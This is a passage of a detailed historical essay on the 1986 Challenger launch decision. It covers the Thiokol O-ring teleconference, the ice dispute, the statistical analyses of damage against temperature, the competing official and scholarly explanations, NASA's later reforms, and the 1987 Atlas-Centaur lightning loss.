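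Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, obtained the forecast, which gave a low of 22°F at around 6 a.m. and 26°F at the planned launch time of 9:38. He asked his colleagues in Utah to recommend a launch temperature and to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, because he wanted engineers, not programme managers, to make the decision.

A first telephone conference began at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, thought Thiokol was advising a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it had only raised questions that the right people needed to look into. Lovingood proposed including Marshall's director, William Lucas, in the next call and warning Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II. At about 6:30 he told Reinartz that if Thiokol persisted, they should not launch. Reinartz did not warn Aldrich,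 and later confirmed to the commission that this had been his own decision.

The main teleconference started at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people at three sites. They had no video link and followed charts, some handwritten, that Thiokol had faxed. Roger Boisjoly argued that cold could make the primary O-ring in a field joint seal too late. The gap in the joint opened during the first 600 milliseconds after ignition. For the first 170 milliseconds, Thiokol expected the secondary O-ring to seal if the primary did not, but after that the secondary was less likely to seal. Cold would make the rubber harder and the grease thicker, so the primary would take longer to move into place. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary was too slow, gas could reach the secondary after it had lost contact with the metal, leaving the joint unsealed.

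Boisjoly's main evidence was 51-C, which flew with its seals at 53°F and came back with jet-black grease behind two of them. Somebody on the line objected that gas had also passed the seals of 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the hardware from both flights and that the damage from the cold one was much worse. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, describe the soot on 61-A as light grey and covering 30 to 40 degrees of the joint's circumference, compared with 80 and 110 degrees on the two 51-C joints. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base".

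Some evidence suggested that the seals could work in the cold. According to Robison and colleagues, Thiokol had fired four motors on test stands with their seals at 47 to 50°F, and the seals had held. Mulloy cited two tests in which a full-size O-ring had sealed under gas pressure at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint. The engineers therefore had a handful of successful cold tests to weigh against one bad cold flight, one milder case on a warm day, and a bench test in which cold rubber did not spring back.

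Lund presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or above, the lowest temperature at which any had flown. He did not predict that the joint would fail, but he later explained that the engineers did not know how far below 53°F they could safely go.

### Marshall's reply

Mulloy then asked for a recommendation from Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who formally advised him. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Thiokol had now advised the appropriate NASA manager against launching, and George Hardy of Marshall had said he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

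Mulloy disputed Thiokol's reasoning. NASA had accepted since 1982 that a field joint might have only one working seal. Thiokol now feared that the primary seal would be slow and that the joint would depend on the secondary. Mulloy thought this still left one effective seal, so the basis for flying had not changed. But the project had accepted the loss of the secondary in 1982 because it trusted the primary, and Mulloy was now relying on the secondary in case the primary did not work. Both positions could hold only if the secondary came under pressure in the first fraction of a second, before the joint opened, and Boisjoly was arguing that the cold would upset that timing.

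Hardy said he was "appalled", or by his own account "somewhat appalled". He told the commission that he was referring to Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. The remark made Lund begin to wonder what he had missed. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room in Utah, said it made little difference to him because managers were used to such comments.

Mulloy also objected to Thiokol proposing a new launch commit criterion on the eve of a launch. He argued that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing criteria, none of which covered joint temperature, and that with a limit of 53°F, NASA might not be able to launch until April. A harsher version of the remark about April later became famous. Mulloy said that people had taken it out of context, and he doubted that anyone outside the room at Kennedy had heard it.

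He had a point about procedure, since a permanent 53-degree rule should have taken more than one evening to consider. But NASA could have postponed a single launch without adopting one. The lack of a limit also did not mean that anybody had examined cold joints and found them safe.

### The dispute over "qualified to 40 degrees"

A manufacturer qualifies a part by using tests and analysis to show that it works across a stated range of conditions. Reinartz said during the teleconference that he understood the motor to be qualified from 40 to 90°F. If that range applied to the whole motor, a launch at 26°F would have been outside it, whether or not the 53-degree recommendation was sound.

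McDonald pressed this point at Kennedy while his colleagues in Utah were off the line. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit referred to the "propellant mean bulk temperature", the average temperature of the fuel, which was about 55°F. McDonald called that "asinine" because the fuel insulated so well that the booster could stand for hours at 100°F below zero while the average fell by only a few degrees. He could see why NASA might dispute the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F, and he doubted that every part of the motor was qualified even to 40°F.

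The records give some support to Mulloy's reading of the temperature requirement, though the requirement was no use for judging the seals. According to the Presidential Commission, a NASA committee on the shuttle's readiness to fly asked in 1980 for test firings at 40 to 90°F and gave that range as a mean bulk propellant temperature. On launch day the propellant was at a calculated 57°F, well within the range. But when Arthur Walker, a physicist on the commission, asked Mulloy how cold a joint with both its putty and its O-rings had been in any test, the lowest figure he knew of was 40°F, from a development motor. Workers had also smoothed the putty in such motors before firing, which they did not do for flight.

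### The caucus

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and the request for a break did come from Thiokol. But Lund remembered Mulloy rejecting the rationale and asking the company to think about other arguments. Just before the break, McDonald asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary O-ring would be in position to seal. Hardy and Mulloy took this as support for launching, although McDonald later argued with Mulloy for a delay.

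The break lasted about half an hour. By Boisjoly's account, Mason began by saying they had to make a management decision. The managers then returned to the tests in which an O-ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing. They concluded that the primary could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. The factor of three roughly fits the erosion on 51-C, but not the deeper erosion on STS-2. The factor also measured how much a ring could burn and still seal, while the engineers worried that a ring would seal too late.

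Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor's structure, kept objecting. Thompson walked up the table, put a pad in front of the managers and sketched the joint again, but stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the blackened grease. He recalled that no engineer ever spoke in favour of launching. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision: Mason, Kilminster, Lund and Calvin Wiggins, who ran the company's space division.

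William Rogers asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he changed hats. Lund answered that the usual burden of proof had been reversed that evening: "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers looked for proof that the motor would not work and could not find it. Lund said he should have noticed the reversal, but did not recognise it until days later. Boisjoly had felt during the call that "we were being put in a position to prove that we should not launch".

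Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that it was impossible to prove that cold seals must fail. Challenger's two boosters had six field joints, and five of them did not fail on the day of the launch.

Other participants did not think the burden of proof had moved. Hardy remembered penetrating questions from all sides, much as in earlier readiness discussions. Brian Russell of Thiokol, whom Robison and colleagues quote, also thought the discussion was very much like a flight readiness review. When Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 p.m., Kilminster said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. This supports Lund and Boisjoly's view that the burden had moved, because inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait if the advocates of a launch had still carried it.

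*Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout by Cherry, reprints Thiokol's written recommendation. The recommendation stated that the temperature data were not conclusive for predicting blow-by past the primary O-ring, and that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat. The managers had accepted Boisjoly's mechanism but overruled him because he had no numbers for it.

Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly felt he had done all he could, and he believed managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide. Marshall's staff did not learn that the engineers in Utah still objected, because every site had muted its line during the caucus. McDonald tried once more after the call ended. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would cancel the launch because of the seals, the ice on the pad and the rough seas in the booster recovery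 area. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualification. They told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it at about 11:45 p.m.

### Who was never told

Around the same time, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about the recovery ships and told him that NASA might lose some parachutes. They also mentioned the ice, but did not tell him that Thiokol engineers had spent the evening opposing the launch over a seal whose failure could kill the crew.

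Mulloy told the commission that the matter was "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved". He reasoned that no launch commit criterion had been violated, so there was nothing to waive, and that projects settled many problems without taking them to Aldrich or to Jesse Moore at Level I. He was right about the criteria, because none set a relevant limit. Aldrich replied that the programme required projects to bring critical problems to Level II and through it to Level I. The field joint was a Criticality 1 item, the most dangerous class. Mulloy's position depended on treating a problem as closed once the contractor's managers had changed their recommendation.

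General Donald Kutyna told Mulloy that after a two-hour argument with Boeing about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy answered that he had told people above him, and named Reinartz and Lucas. Reinartz was in the launch decision chain but had already decided not to take the matter further. Lucas, who was outside the chain, had heard about the concern at his motel at about 7 p.m. At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told him it was settled, and he saw Kilminster's signed fax. Lucas admitted that by then he knew of an initial recommendation against launching below 53°F, but he didn't pass it on because he understood that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were almost unanimously opposed.

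Rogers later asked Moore, Aldrich, Launch Director James Thomas and the director of Kennedy Space Center whether they had known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. All four said no.

### What the written limits covered

The launch commit criteria included a temperature range of 31 to 99°F. The forecast for the scheduled launch time of 9:38 was 26°F, below that range. After a two-hour delay, the air had warmed to 36°F by the launch at 11:38. This met the criterion but was still 15 degrees colder than the coldest previous launch.

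| Quantity | Written limit | Value on 28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 31 to 99°F | 36°F at launch |
| Average temperature of the booster fuel | At least 40°F | About 57°F |
| Surface temperature of the boosters | None | About 25°F on the left, 8°F on the right |
| Temperature of the field joints | None | 28°F, give or take 5, at the coldest point of the joint that failed |

Investigators estimated the joint temperature after the accident. The ice team took the surface readings with an infrared thermometer when it inspected the pad between 7 and 9 a.m. The 8-degree reading came from near the bottom of the right booster, in the region of the joint that failed. Charles Stevenson, who supervised the team, was in radio contact with the launch controllers but did not report the booster readings. He told the commission that his limits concerned ice and frost on the External Tank and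 that he had no requirement for the boosters. In the same exchange he gave a figure of 19 degrees for the area near the failed joint, so the exact reading is uncertain. The exact value would not have mattered, because no rule set a minimum temperature for the booster surface.

### The ice on the launch pad

The second dispute began overnight. Technicians normally protected the launch pad's pipes from freezing by draining them. With a launch only hours away, they let the water trickle instead, which they had never done before, and it froze in the wind. By morning, icicles up to two feet long hung from the fixed service structure, the tower beside the shuttle, including at the level where the crew boarded. Stevenson told the commission that no shuttle had ever launched with so much ice on the pad.

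Engineers at Kennedy Space Center calculated that ice falling from the tower would land about 16 feet out, short of the Orbiter. The calculation left out aspiration, the rush of air that the boosters draw in at ignition. Rockwell, which had built the Orbiter, accepted that falling ice would probably miss. But its engineers worried that the engines would throw up ice already on the platform, or that aspiration would pull it in, and that it would strike the Orbiter's heat-shielding tiles. They had no data from a launch in such conditions.

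Rocco Petrone, the president of Rockwell's shuttle division, was in California. According to the testimony in the commission's report, he told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was not safe to launch. His message grew weaker as others passed it on:

- Robert Glaysher testified that he told the 9 a.m. meeting of the Mission Management Team that Rockwell could not "100 percent assure" a safe flight, then corrected himself to say that it "cannot assure" one.
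- Martin Cioffoletti said that Rockwell had too little data to be certain that nothing would hit the vehicle. He believed Aldrich understood that this was not approval.
- John Peller, asked by telephone whether dangerous damage was likely, said that it was probably unlikely but that he could not prove it wouldn't happen. He never used the words "no-go".

Aldrich, who led the meeting, heard Rockwell decline to give an unqualified "go" because of a small extra risk it could not quantify, but he did not hear it ask for a delay. Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering at Kennedy, said it had not sounded like Rockwell's usual "no-go". Three NASA engineering managers, including Lamberth, recommended launching, and Aldrich agreed.

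After Cioffoletti testified, Kutyna told Petrone that "maybe" was not an answer and asked whether anyone had asked Rockwell for a "go" or "no-go". Petrone, who had not been in the room, could not say, but he described the meeting as a technical evaluation and thought the poll had taken place earlier. Aldrich's account was that he did ask Rockwell for its position, received a qualified reply, and did not press for a yes or no.

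The commission called Rockwell's advice ambiguous and, like Aldrich, found it hard to conclude that the company had recommended against launching. Rockwell also made no further call, although NASA had asked everyone to contact Aldrich or Moore with any objection about the weather. But the commissioners still thought the decision to launch questionable, because NASA knew that the effect of the ice was uncertain and that debris was a danger. They added that somebody should have told the crew about ice on their emergency escape route. The ice played no part in the accident.

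Unlike Thiokol's doubts, Rockwell's reached Level II, so better reporting alone would not have been enough. Thiokol had clearly opposed the launch before reversing its position, whereas Rockwell had said only that it lacked the data to vouch for safety. Aldrich, who had calculations from his own engineers, did not treat that as a refusal.

At 11:38 a.m. the boosters ignited. Less than a second later, cameras recorded smoke at the lowest field joint of the right booster. A flame appeared there about 58 seconds into the flight, and Challenger broke apart about 15 seconds later.

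### What the flight records could have shown

In the argument about temperature, managers had compared only the flights that came back with damaged seals. Damage had occurred at 53°F and at 75°F, so cold did not seem to matter. The Presidential Commission pointed out that the undamaged flights had all been warm, which suggested that cold did matter.

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley worked this out in a 1989 article, whose introduction Cherry reprints. They plotted the number of damaged field-joint O-rings against joint temperature. The points for the seven flights with damage form a U, high at both ends and flat in the middle. Adding the other flights puts a long row of zeros on the right, all above 65°F. Cherry adds that the U depends heavily on flight 61-A. If that flight had had one damaged ring instead of two, even the incomplete plot might have suggested the right answer.

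Simonoff (1999) lists the 23 flights with recovered boosters. Seven had damage, including the four coldest. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that those seven would include the four coldest would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the evidence for a link, because the cold group was chosen after looking at the results.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which avoids choosing a cut-off. It assumes that the chance *p* of damage to a ring varies smoothly with temperature *T*:

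log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*

The analyst finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the actual record most probable. Each flight has six primary O-rings, one for each field joint, so a flight without damage counts as six undamaged rings at its launch temperature. Leaving out the flights without damage removes most of the evidence that warm seals were usually undamaged. When the model is fitted to all 23 flights, each ring has about a 5 percent chance of damage at 70°F and a 72 percent chance at 36°F. The expected number of damaged rings at 36°F is about four of the six, with a 95 percent confidence interval of one to six.

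Every damaged joint had held until then, so the three statisticians also needed to estimate how likely damage was to lead to disaster. They used a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of the separate failures that together would destroy the vehicle. They estimated the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F, which they gave as the forecast for launch time. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent.

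These figures are rough, partly because the estimate for 31°F extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest seals on any earlier flight, which were at 53°F. Leak-check pressure may also have contributed to the damage. NASA had raised it over the same years, and the Presidential Commission found damage to field joints more often at the highest pressure. But even a 13 percent chance of disaster would not have met the standard that Lund and Boisjoly described for stopping the launch, because it leaves an 87 percent chance that the joints would hold. It would have been enough only if the people who wanted to launch had been required to show that it was safe.

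Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers in his book *Visual Explanations*. He argued that nobody would have dared to launch if the engineers had drawn one proper graph of damage against temperature. Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have drawn it because they knew the seal temperatures of only two earlier flights, 51-C and 61-A. Air temperatures would not have been enough, because a seal warms slowly. When 51-C launched, the air was at 64°F and the seals were at 53°F. Tufte had also plotted every kind of damage, while the engineers particularly feared gas getting past a ring that had not sealed.

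Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in that article, but Tufte's count of the charts agrees with his on the main point, that they gave temperatures for only two flights with damage. It is therefore doubtful that anyone on the teleconference had the seven-flight plot in front of them, although the 1989 article suggests they did. The missing temperatures could have been obtained. Boisjoly had requested the air temperature at each launch, along with other data, in September 1985, but he had received none of it by the night of the teleconference four months later.

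## What investigators and historians blamed

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in June 1986, and a committee of Congress disagreed with parts of its verdict that October. Ten years later, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the commission's portrayal of managers as reckless. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, objected to her account.

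The accounts agree on most of the facts, including the years of burnt seals, the objections that Thiokol's managers overruled, and the failure to tell Arnold Aldrich or Jesse Moore. The commission, the committee and Vaughan also agree that the flight readiness review for Challenger followed NASA's procedure. They disagree about why the procedure let the launch go ahead, and each explanation suggests a different fix.

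### Facts that did not reach the top

The commission blamed the decision on missing information. It thought the people who approved the launch were "highly unlikely" to have gone ahead if they had known about the problems with the seals and Thiokol's objections. It was also troubled by what it saw as a tendency among Marshall's managers to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally.

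Aldrich's testimony is the best evidence for this. He described several ways the news could have reached him at Level II, apart from a call about the teleconference. In the summer of 1985, Marshall and headquarters reviewed the seals together without involving his office. They also arranged the money for new motor cases between themselves, so no budget request alerted him. The booster project had stopped classing erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no anomaly reports that he would have had to close.

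Dunar and Waring (1999), in *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of their history of Marshall, report that Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence from the conclusions of the August 1985 briefing at headquarters. The sentence stated that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. They also quote Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, on the "certain amount of 'them' and 'us'" between the centres. Houston thought this rivalry had kept Stanley Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy from calling Aldrich, who worked for Johnson, about the seals.

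It is less certain that a call would have stopped the launch. Launch Director James Thomas and William Lucas both testified that fuller information would have changed their positions, but they said so after seven people had died. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) criticised Marshall for not telling Aldrich and Moore, but found no evidence that the outcome would have been different if it had. Reinartz also doubted that it would have been. Thiokol had already changed its recommendation when he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich that night, so they could have described the concern as one that experts had raised and settled. Lucas heard roughly that at 5 a.m. and took no action.

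Aldrich did hear about the ice on the pad and went ahead with the launch. The House committee judged that decision imprudent and reported that, according to analysis after the flight, some ice had travelled far enough to hit the shuttle.

To improve escalation, managers would therefore have to report disagreement to their superiors along with the final recommendation. Lucas got the recommendation from Kilminster's signed fax, but he could not tell from it how many engineers were opposed.

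The commission also concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Dunar and Waring found a motive that the commission had overlooked. On 26 December 1985 NASA had announced bidding rules for a second supplier of booster motors, which threatened Thiokol's monopoly just as its contract was due for renewal. Marshall's managers replied that the contract also penalised a failed launch, and that they had never asked Thiokol to change its advice. Robert Lund himself blamed the reversed burden of proof. Thiokol had good reason to please NASA, but the evidence that this swayed the four managers who made the decision is circumstantial.

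### Years of poor technical judgement

The House committee thought the commission had put too much weight on communication. It saw the fundamental problem as "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top NASA and contractor staff, who had failed to act decisively as the problems with the joints grew. Managers at every level had received information about the flaws, but nobody proposed grounding the shuttle, and NASA kept flying while it followed a 27-month plan to correct the joint.

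The committee accepted that information had been lost on its way to senior managers, but it attributed this to delegation. Senior managers had left technical judgements to people below them, who passed on what they considered important. The committee found no evidence that middle managers had suppressed anything they themselves thought significant. It also complained that NASA circulated too much information, with little indication of what mattered.

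*Casing Joint Design*, the chapter of the committee's report on the seals, shows how poorly people had understood the joint. It describes the March 1984 decision to tolerate some erosion as accepting "an allowable percentage of failure". It also sets out a probable sequence for the accident, in which stiff rubber was only one factor. Where the joint failed, the gap between the metal faces was about 0.004 inches instead of about 0.020, too tight for the primary O-ring to move promptly into place. Seven inches of rain had fallen while the shuttle stood on the pad. Tests after the accident confirmed that water in the joint would have frozen and could have pushed the secondary O-ring, which Mulloy had been counting on as his backup, out of position.

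Dunar and Waring set out to give Marshall's side of the story, but their conclusions were close to the committee's. They argue that the managers kept quiet because they believed the joint was safe, and that no conspiracy was needed to explain their silence. But they conclude that this confidence "rested on weak engineering analysis". For example, Thiokol's computer model of erosion showed that gas was unlikely to burn through a primary O-ring that had sealed. The model's data came from flights and tests that had all ended without a catastrophe, so it could hardly have predicted one.

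Mulloy came to a similar view. In a 1988 interview he said that if there had been a fatal error, it was accepting the damage on flight 51-B. Chris Kraft, a former director of Johnson, called it "a cardinal sin" to keep flying after that without fixing the joint.

However, the committee separated judgement from communication too sharply. Headquarters judged the seals without knowing about the launch constraint or the deleted warning about cold, so some of its poor judgement came from incomplete reports. Robert Ebeling had wanted to halt shipments of motors, so it was not quite true that nobody had thought of stopping.

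If judgement was the main failure, a gate needs people who can challenge an analysis. The committee faulted NASA's safety staff for not critiquing the engineering explanation of the seal problem and for not giving senior managers an independent view at the readiness reviews.

### How the damage became acceptable

Vaughan set out to write about misconduct. She chose the three most controversial rule violations from the commission's report and looked up the rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalled that NASA's procedures had allowed what the managers did in every case. The commissioners had thought "waive" meant ignoring a launch constraint, but she found that a waiver at NASA recorded that an extra review had justified an exception.

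She then reconstructed the history of the seals flight by flight from 1977, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 official interviews, and her own interviews. The resulting book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calls the launch a mistake rather than misconduct.

She begins by explaining that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle and that something unexpected happened on every flight. "The Acceptable Risk Process", a 1981 NASA document, stated that some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could, and that they had to decide before each launch whether it was acceptable. The words "acceptable risk" therefore appeared on charts for parts all over the shuttle. Richard Feynman had been astonished to find them on the booster charts, but the commission had looked only at those charts.

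When a damaged O-ring came back, engineers first treated it as a sign of danger. They studied it, found a cause, made a repair or calculated a margin, and reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. The next flight landed safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis. The decision to accept the damage became the precedent for the next one, so slightly worse damage needed only a slightly larger allowance. Vaughan called the outcome "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The engineers who later opposed the launch had written many of these analyses.

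The order in which evidence arrived made the drift hard to see. A damaged seal might be followed by a repair and several clean flights, which suggested that the repair had worked. Other damage seemed to have causes unlikely to recur. By the time damage was frequent, people no longer found it unusual.

The readiness review was supposed to break this pattern, and Vaughan describes it as adversarial and open to everyone. But each level passed a shorter version to the next. The lowest level spent a day arguing over a thick stack of charts, while the top level spent ten minutes on two pages that left out the doubts and contradictory data. The senior board therefore approved a conclusion without seeing the evidence that might have overturned it. Vaughan writes that the review "ratified" flying with erosion. She calls this loss of information "structural secrecy" because it happened without anyone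 having to hide anything.

Outside inspectors did not help much either. They were independent, but they visited rarely and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

Parts of this account fit the record very well, including how mention of the 61-B damage disappeared between one board and another in December 1985. The claim that managers broke no rules is harder to defend. Marshall had broken the rule on reporting launch constraints to Level II and, by Aldrich's account, the rule on reporting critical problems. The House committee thought Reinartz might have violated the policy on readiness reviews by not telling Moore about the teleconference. It also found that NASA had waived some launch commit criteria on the morning of the launch without a valid technical reason. Vaughan's correction about waivers is convincing, but it covers only how Mulloy lifted the constraint,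 not the silence afterwards.

Vaughan's mechanism also explains the years before the launch better than the decision to launch. The reviews had come to accept erosion in small steps because the damage lay within past experience. The cold was far outside anything the seals had flown in, so by the same test it should have stopped the launch. Vaughan argues that managers and engineers debated that night in their usual terms, which required numbers to overturn an accepted risk, and Boisjoly had none.

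On this account, a gate needs outside reviewers who examine the risks a project has already accepted. They would need the original inspection findings, since a summary would contain the project's own judgement of what was serious. They would also have to compare any damage with what the design was meant to allow, rather than with the last flight, which may have been damaged too.

### The engineers who objected

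Allan McDonald and Boisjoly gave a simpler explanation. They said Thiokol's engineers had given a clear warning that specified a temperature, and managers had overridden it. McDonald agreed with Lund that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, and he felt pressured by this. Boisjoly thought the people at Marshall had been determined to launch.

Both men were speaking after the accident, but some evidence from the night itself supports them. Dunar and Waring found that during the teleconference William Riehl, a materials engineer at Marshall, wrote a note asking whether anyone had ever expected to see Marshall want to fly when Thiokol did not. At Kennedy, Cecil Houston told his Thiokol counterpart that he was surprised, because Marshall was usually the more cautious of the two. Neither Riehl nor Houston was defending a position he had taken in the argument.

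Marshall also had dissenters. Ben Powers, a motor engineer, told both his superior and the boosters' chief engineer that he supported Thiokol "100 percent" and that it was too cold to launch. Neither told George Hardy, the senior Marshall official in Huntsville. Hardy had asked his advisers not to let him make "a dumb mistake", but he did not poll all the engineers in the room. Powers explained that "you don't override your chain of command". On the morning of the launch, he told a colleague that the crew had no better than an even chance.

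Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. By her account they made mostly minor corrections, and only Boisjoly objected to the argument. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He was angry that her explanation seemed to leave nobody with a choice because of culture and history. His objection is serious because the people involved did make different choices. McDonald kept arguing after the teleconference ended, and Reinartz decided not to call Aldrich.

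In reply, Vaughan pointed to the earlier record, where she found that Boisjoly had also agreed, before the teleconference of 27 January, that the boosters were an acceptable risk. His testimony partly supports this. He told the commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, "normal being within the data base we had". But he had accepted the risk only within those conditions, and NASA was about to go beyond them. Vaughan also criticised the commission for hearing only one side of the engineering argument. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those in favour.

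The claim that managers "knowingly" overrode a warning could mean that they knew engineers objected or that they expected the joint to fail. Thiokol's four managers knew that their engineers objected, but Marshall's managers did not know that the engineers still objected after the caucus. There is no good evidence that anyone who approved the launch expected the joint to fail. Mulloy and Hardy had bad reasons for trusting it, but they stated them openly on the teleconference.

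Protecting objectors would probably have helped Powers. It would have done less for Boisjoly, who spoke freely and at length to the managers who then overruled him. He had no power over the decision and no way to take it to somebody outside the company. Reinartz asked everyone on the teleconference whether anyone disagreed, which was a poor substitute for asking each engineer by name.

### How far the schedule was to blame

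The sharpest disagreement is about the flight rate. The House committee found that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and it admitted that Congress had helped to create the pressure. It also concluded that engineers had recognised the joint problem in time to redesign it, but that schedules and cost had taken priority over safety. Yet the committee did not mention the schedule in its 11 findings on how NASA decided to launch Challenger. It instead blamed faulty engineering analysis, weak safety oversight, Marshall's reaction to Thiokol's engineers, and the handling of the ice.

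Vaughan doubted that managers had risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. NASA delayed launches so often that the press mocked it. By her count it had delayed Challenger's flight three times and the one before it seven times, and the same booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once caused a two-month delay. These delays are good evidence that NASA would wait for a reason it recognised, but weaker evidence about how it treated worries that engineers could not quantify.

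In her view, production pressure acted earlier, by shaping what people thought deserved their time. A manager on the booster project told her he had spent far more of each day on parachutes than on joints, because if a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said, and that cost little. The project's chief engineer recalled that a redesign needed a strong reason because it would take money and time, and nobody was saying the vehicle was unsafe.

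Mulloy's remark about April, made the night before the launch, shows he was thinking about future launches. But he also gave technical reasons, and the testimony doesn't show which mattered more to him.

The evidence is stronger for the months before, when NASA chose to fly while it worked on a repair. Thiokol had assigned five full-time engineers, out of 2,500 employees, to its seal task force. To get more money for the work, the company would have had to ask NASA for an engineering change and so admit that its design had failed. Dunar and Waring cite an earlier analysis by Vaughan, which found that Thiokol could earn up to 14 percent of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 percent for its safety record.

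## What NASA changed, and how later objections to launching were decided, 1986 to 2026

NASA did not fly the shuttle again until September 1988. In the meantime it redesigned the booster joints and took several decisions away from project managers. In June 1987 it set out a new arrangement that made a Director at headquarters responsible for the whole shuttle programme. A deputy at Johnson managed the programme from day to day, and another at Kennedy managed operations. The deputy at Kennedy, the astronaut Robert Crippen, chaired the Mission Management Team and had final authority to commit to a launch.

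### Constraints, signatures and launch criteria

The reform most relevant to the O-rings concerned launch constraints. In 1985 Lawrence Mulloy had waived the constraint on his own boosters six times without Jesse Moore or Arnold Aldrich knowing that it existed. Under the new process, project managers and safety staff could recommend constraints and the deputy at Johnson assessed each proposal, but only the Director could impose, remove or waive a constraint. Every flight readiness review would go through the constraints on that mission.

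This made it much harder to grant a waiver quietly, but it did not guarantee a better decision. Headquarters had received a long briefing on the burnt seals in August 1985 and still let the flights continue.

The Associate Administrator still chaired the readiness review two weeks before launch. Each project manager and contractor now signed the certificate at that meeting and reaffirmed it the day before launch. Safety staff took part in both meetings, and NASA promised to record them and publish minutes. The astronauts also gained a formal role. Their director had to certify that the crew had no unresolved issues with the mission or the hardware, and the commander or a representative attended the review.

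The Presidential Commission had asked for a safety panel that reported to the shuttle's programme manager. NASA placed the panel under the agency's safety office instead, to make it more independent. The panel was still only partly independent, because its chairman, the astronaut Bryan O'Connor, also worked for the shuttle programme.

NASA also began rewriting the launch commit criteria in April 1987. According to the same NASA report, each criterion would now include the technical reason for the limit and any workaround that would let the countdown continue after a violation. The reason could help a controller facing an unforeseen condition, and a written workaround would settle in advance what people might otherwise argue about with minutes left.

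In October 1987 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked NASA's progress. Its report, *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987), found that NASA had addressed, or was addressing, the intent of all 39 of the commission's recommendations, but had not yet devised criteria for acceptable landing conditions at Kennedy.

### Atlas-Centaur 67

While this work was under way, NASA lost an uncrewed rocket to lightning. Atlas-Centaur 67 lifted off from Cape Canaveral on 26 March 1987 with a Navy communications satellite and was struck about 48 seconds later. According to *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident*, a paper that draws on the NASA investigation board's studies, the current sent a stray signal into the wiring of the rocket's computer. The rocket swerved and broke apart.

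The rocket had triggered the lightning. Roeder and McNamara explain in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* that a rocket and its hot exhaust conduct electricity and together concentrate the electric field in the air around them. A rocket can trigger a strike in a field a hundred times weaker than natural lightning requires, so a cloud with no lightning in it may still be dangerous. NASA had known about the hazard since 1969, when Apollo 12 was struck twice in its first minute of flight and continued to the Moon.

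*Weather and launch failures*, a later commentary in The Space Review, lists the weather limits that applied to launches in 1987. A rocket could not launch within three miles of a thunderstorm or observed lightning, or fly through a thunderstorm. Its path also could not cross a cloud layer 5,000 feet thick if any part of the layer was at freezing temperature.

The launch team struggled to find out whether the weather met these limits. Storms kept a weather aircraft on the ground at its base, and lightning forced away the helicopters that were watching for it. Only some of the data from passing aircraft suggested a reasonably clear path. Finally the Air Force meteorologist said, "Okay, I'm go if you are."

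His job was to report whether the conditions met the limits. According to the commentary, his answer meant "I don't know", but the launch team took it as a yes. It was also unclear who should have pressed him. The Air Force had bought the satellite for the Navy, NASA had bought the rocket for the Air Force, and General Dynamics, which made the rocket, was claiming the launch as a commercial operation under its own control. The officials and experts were in several buildings.

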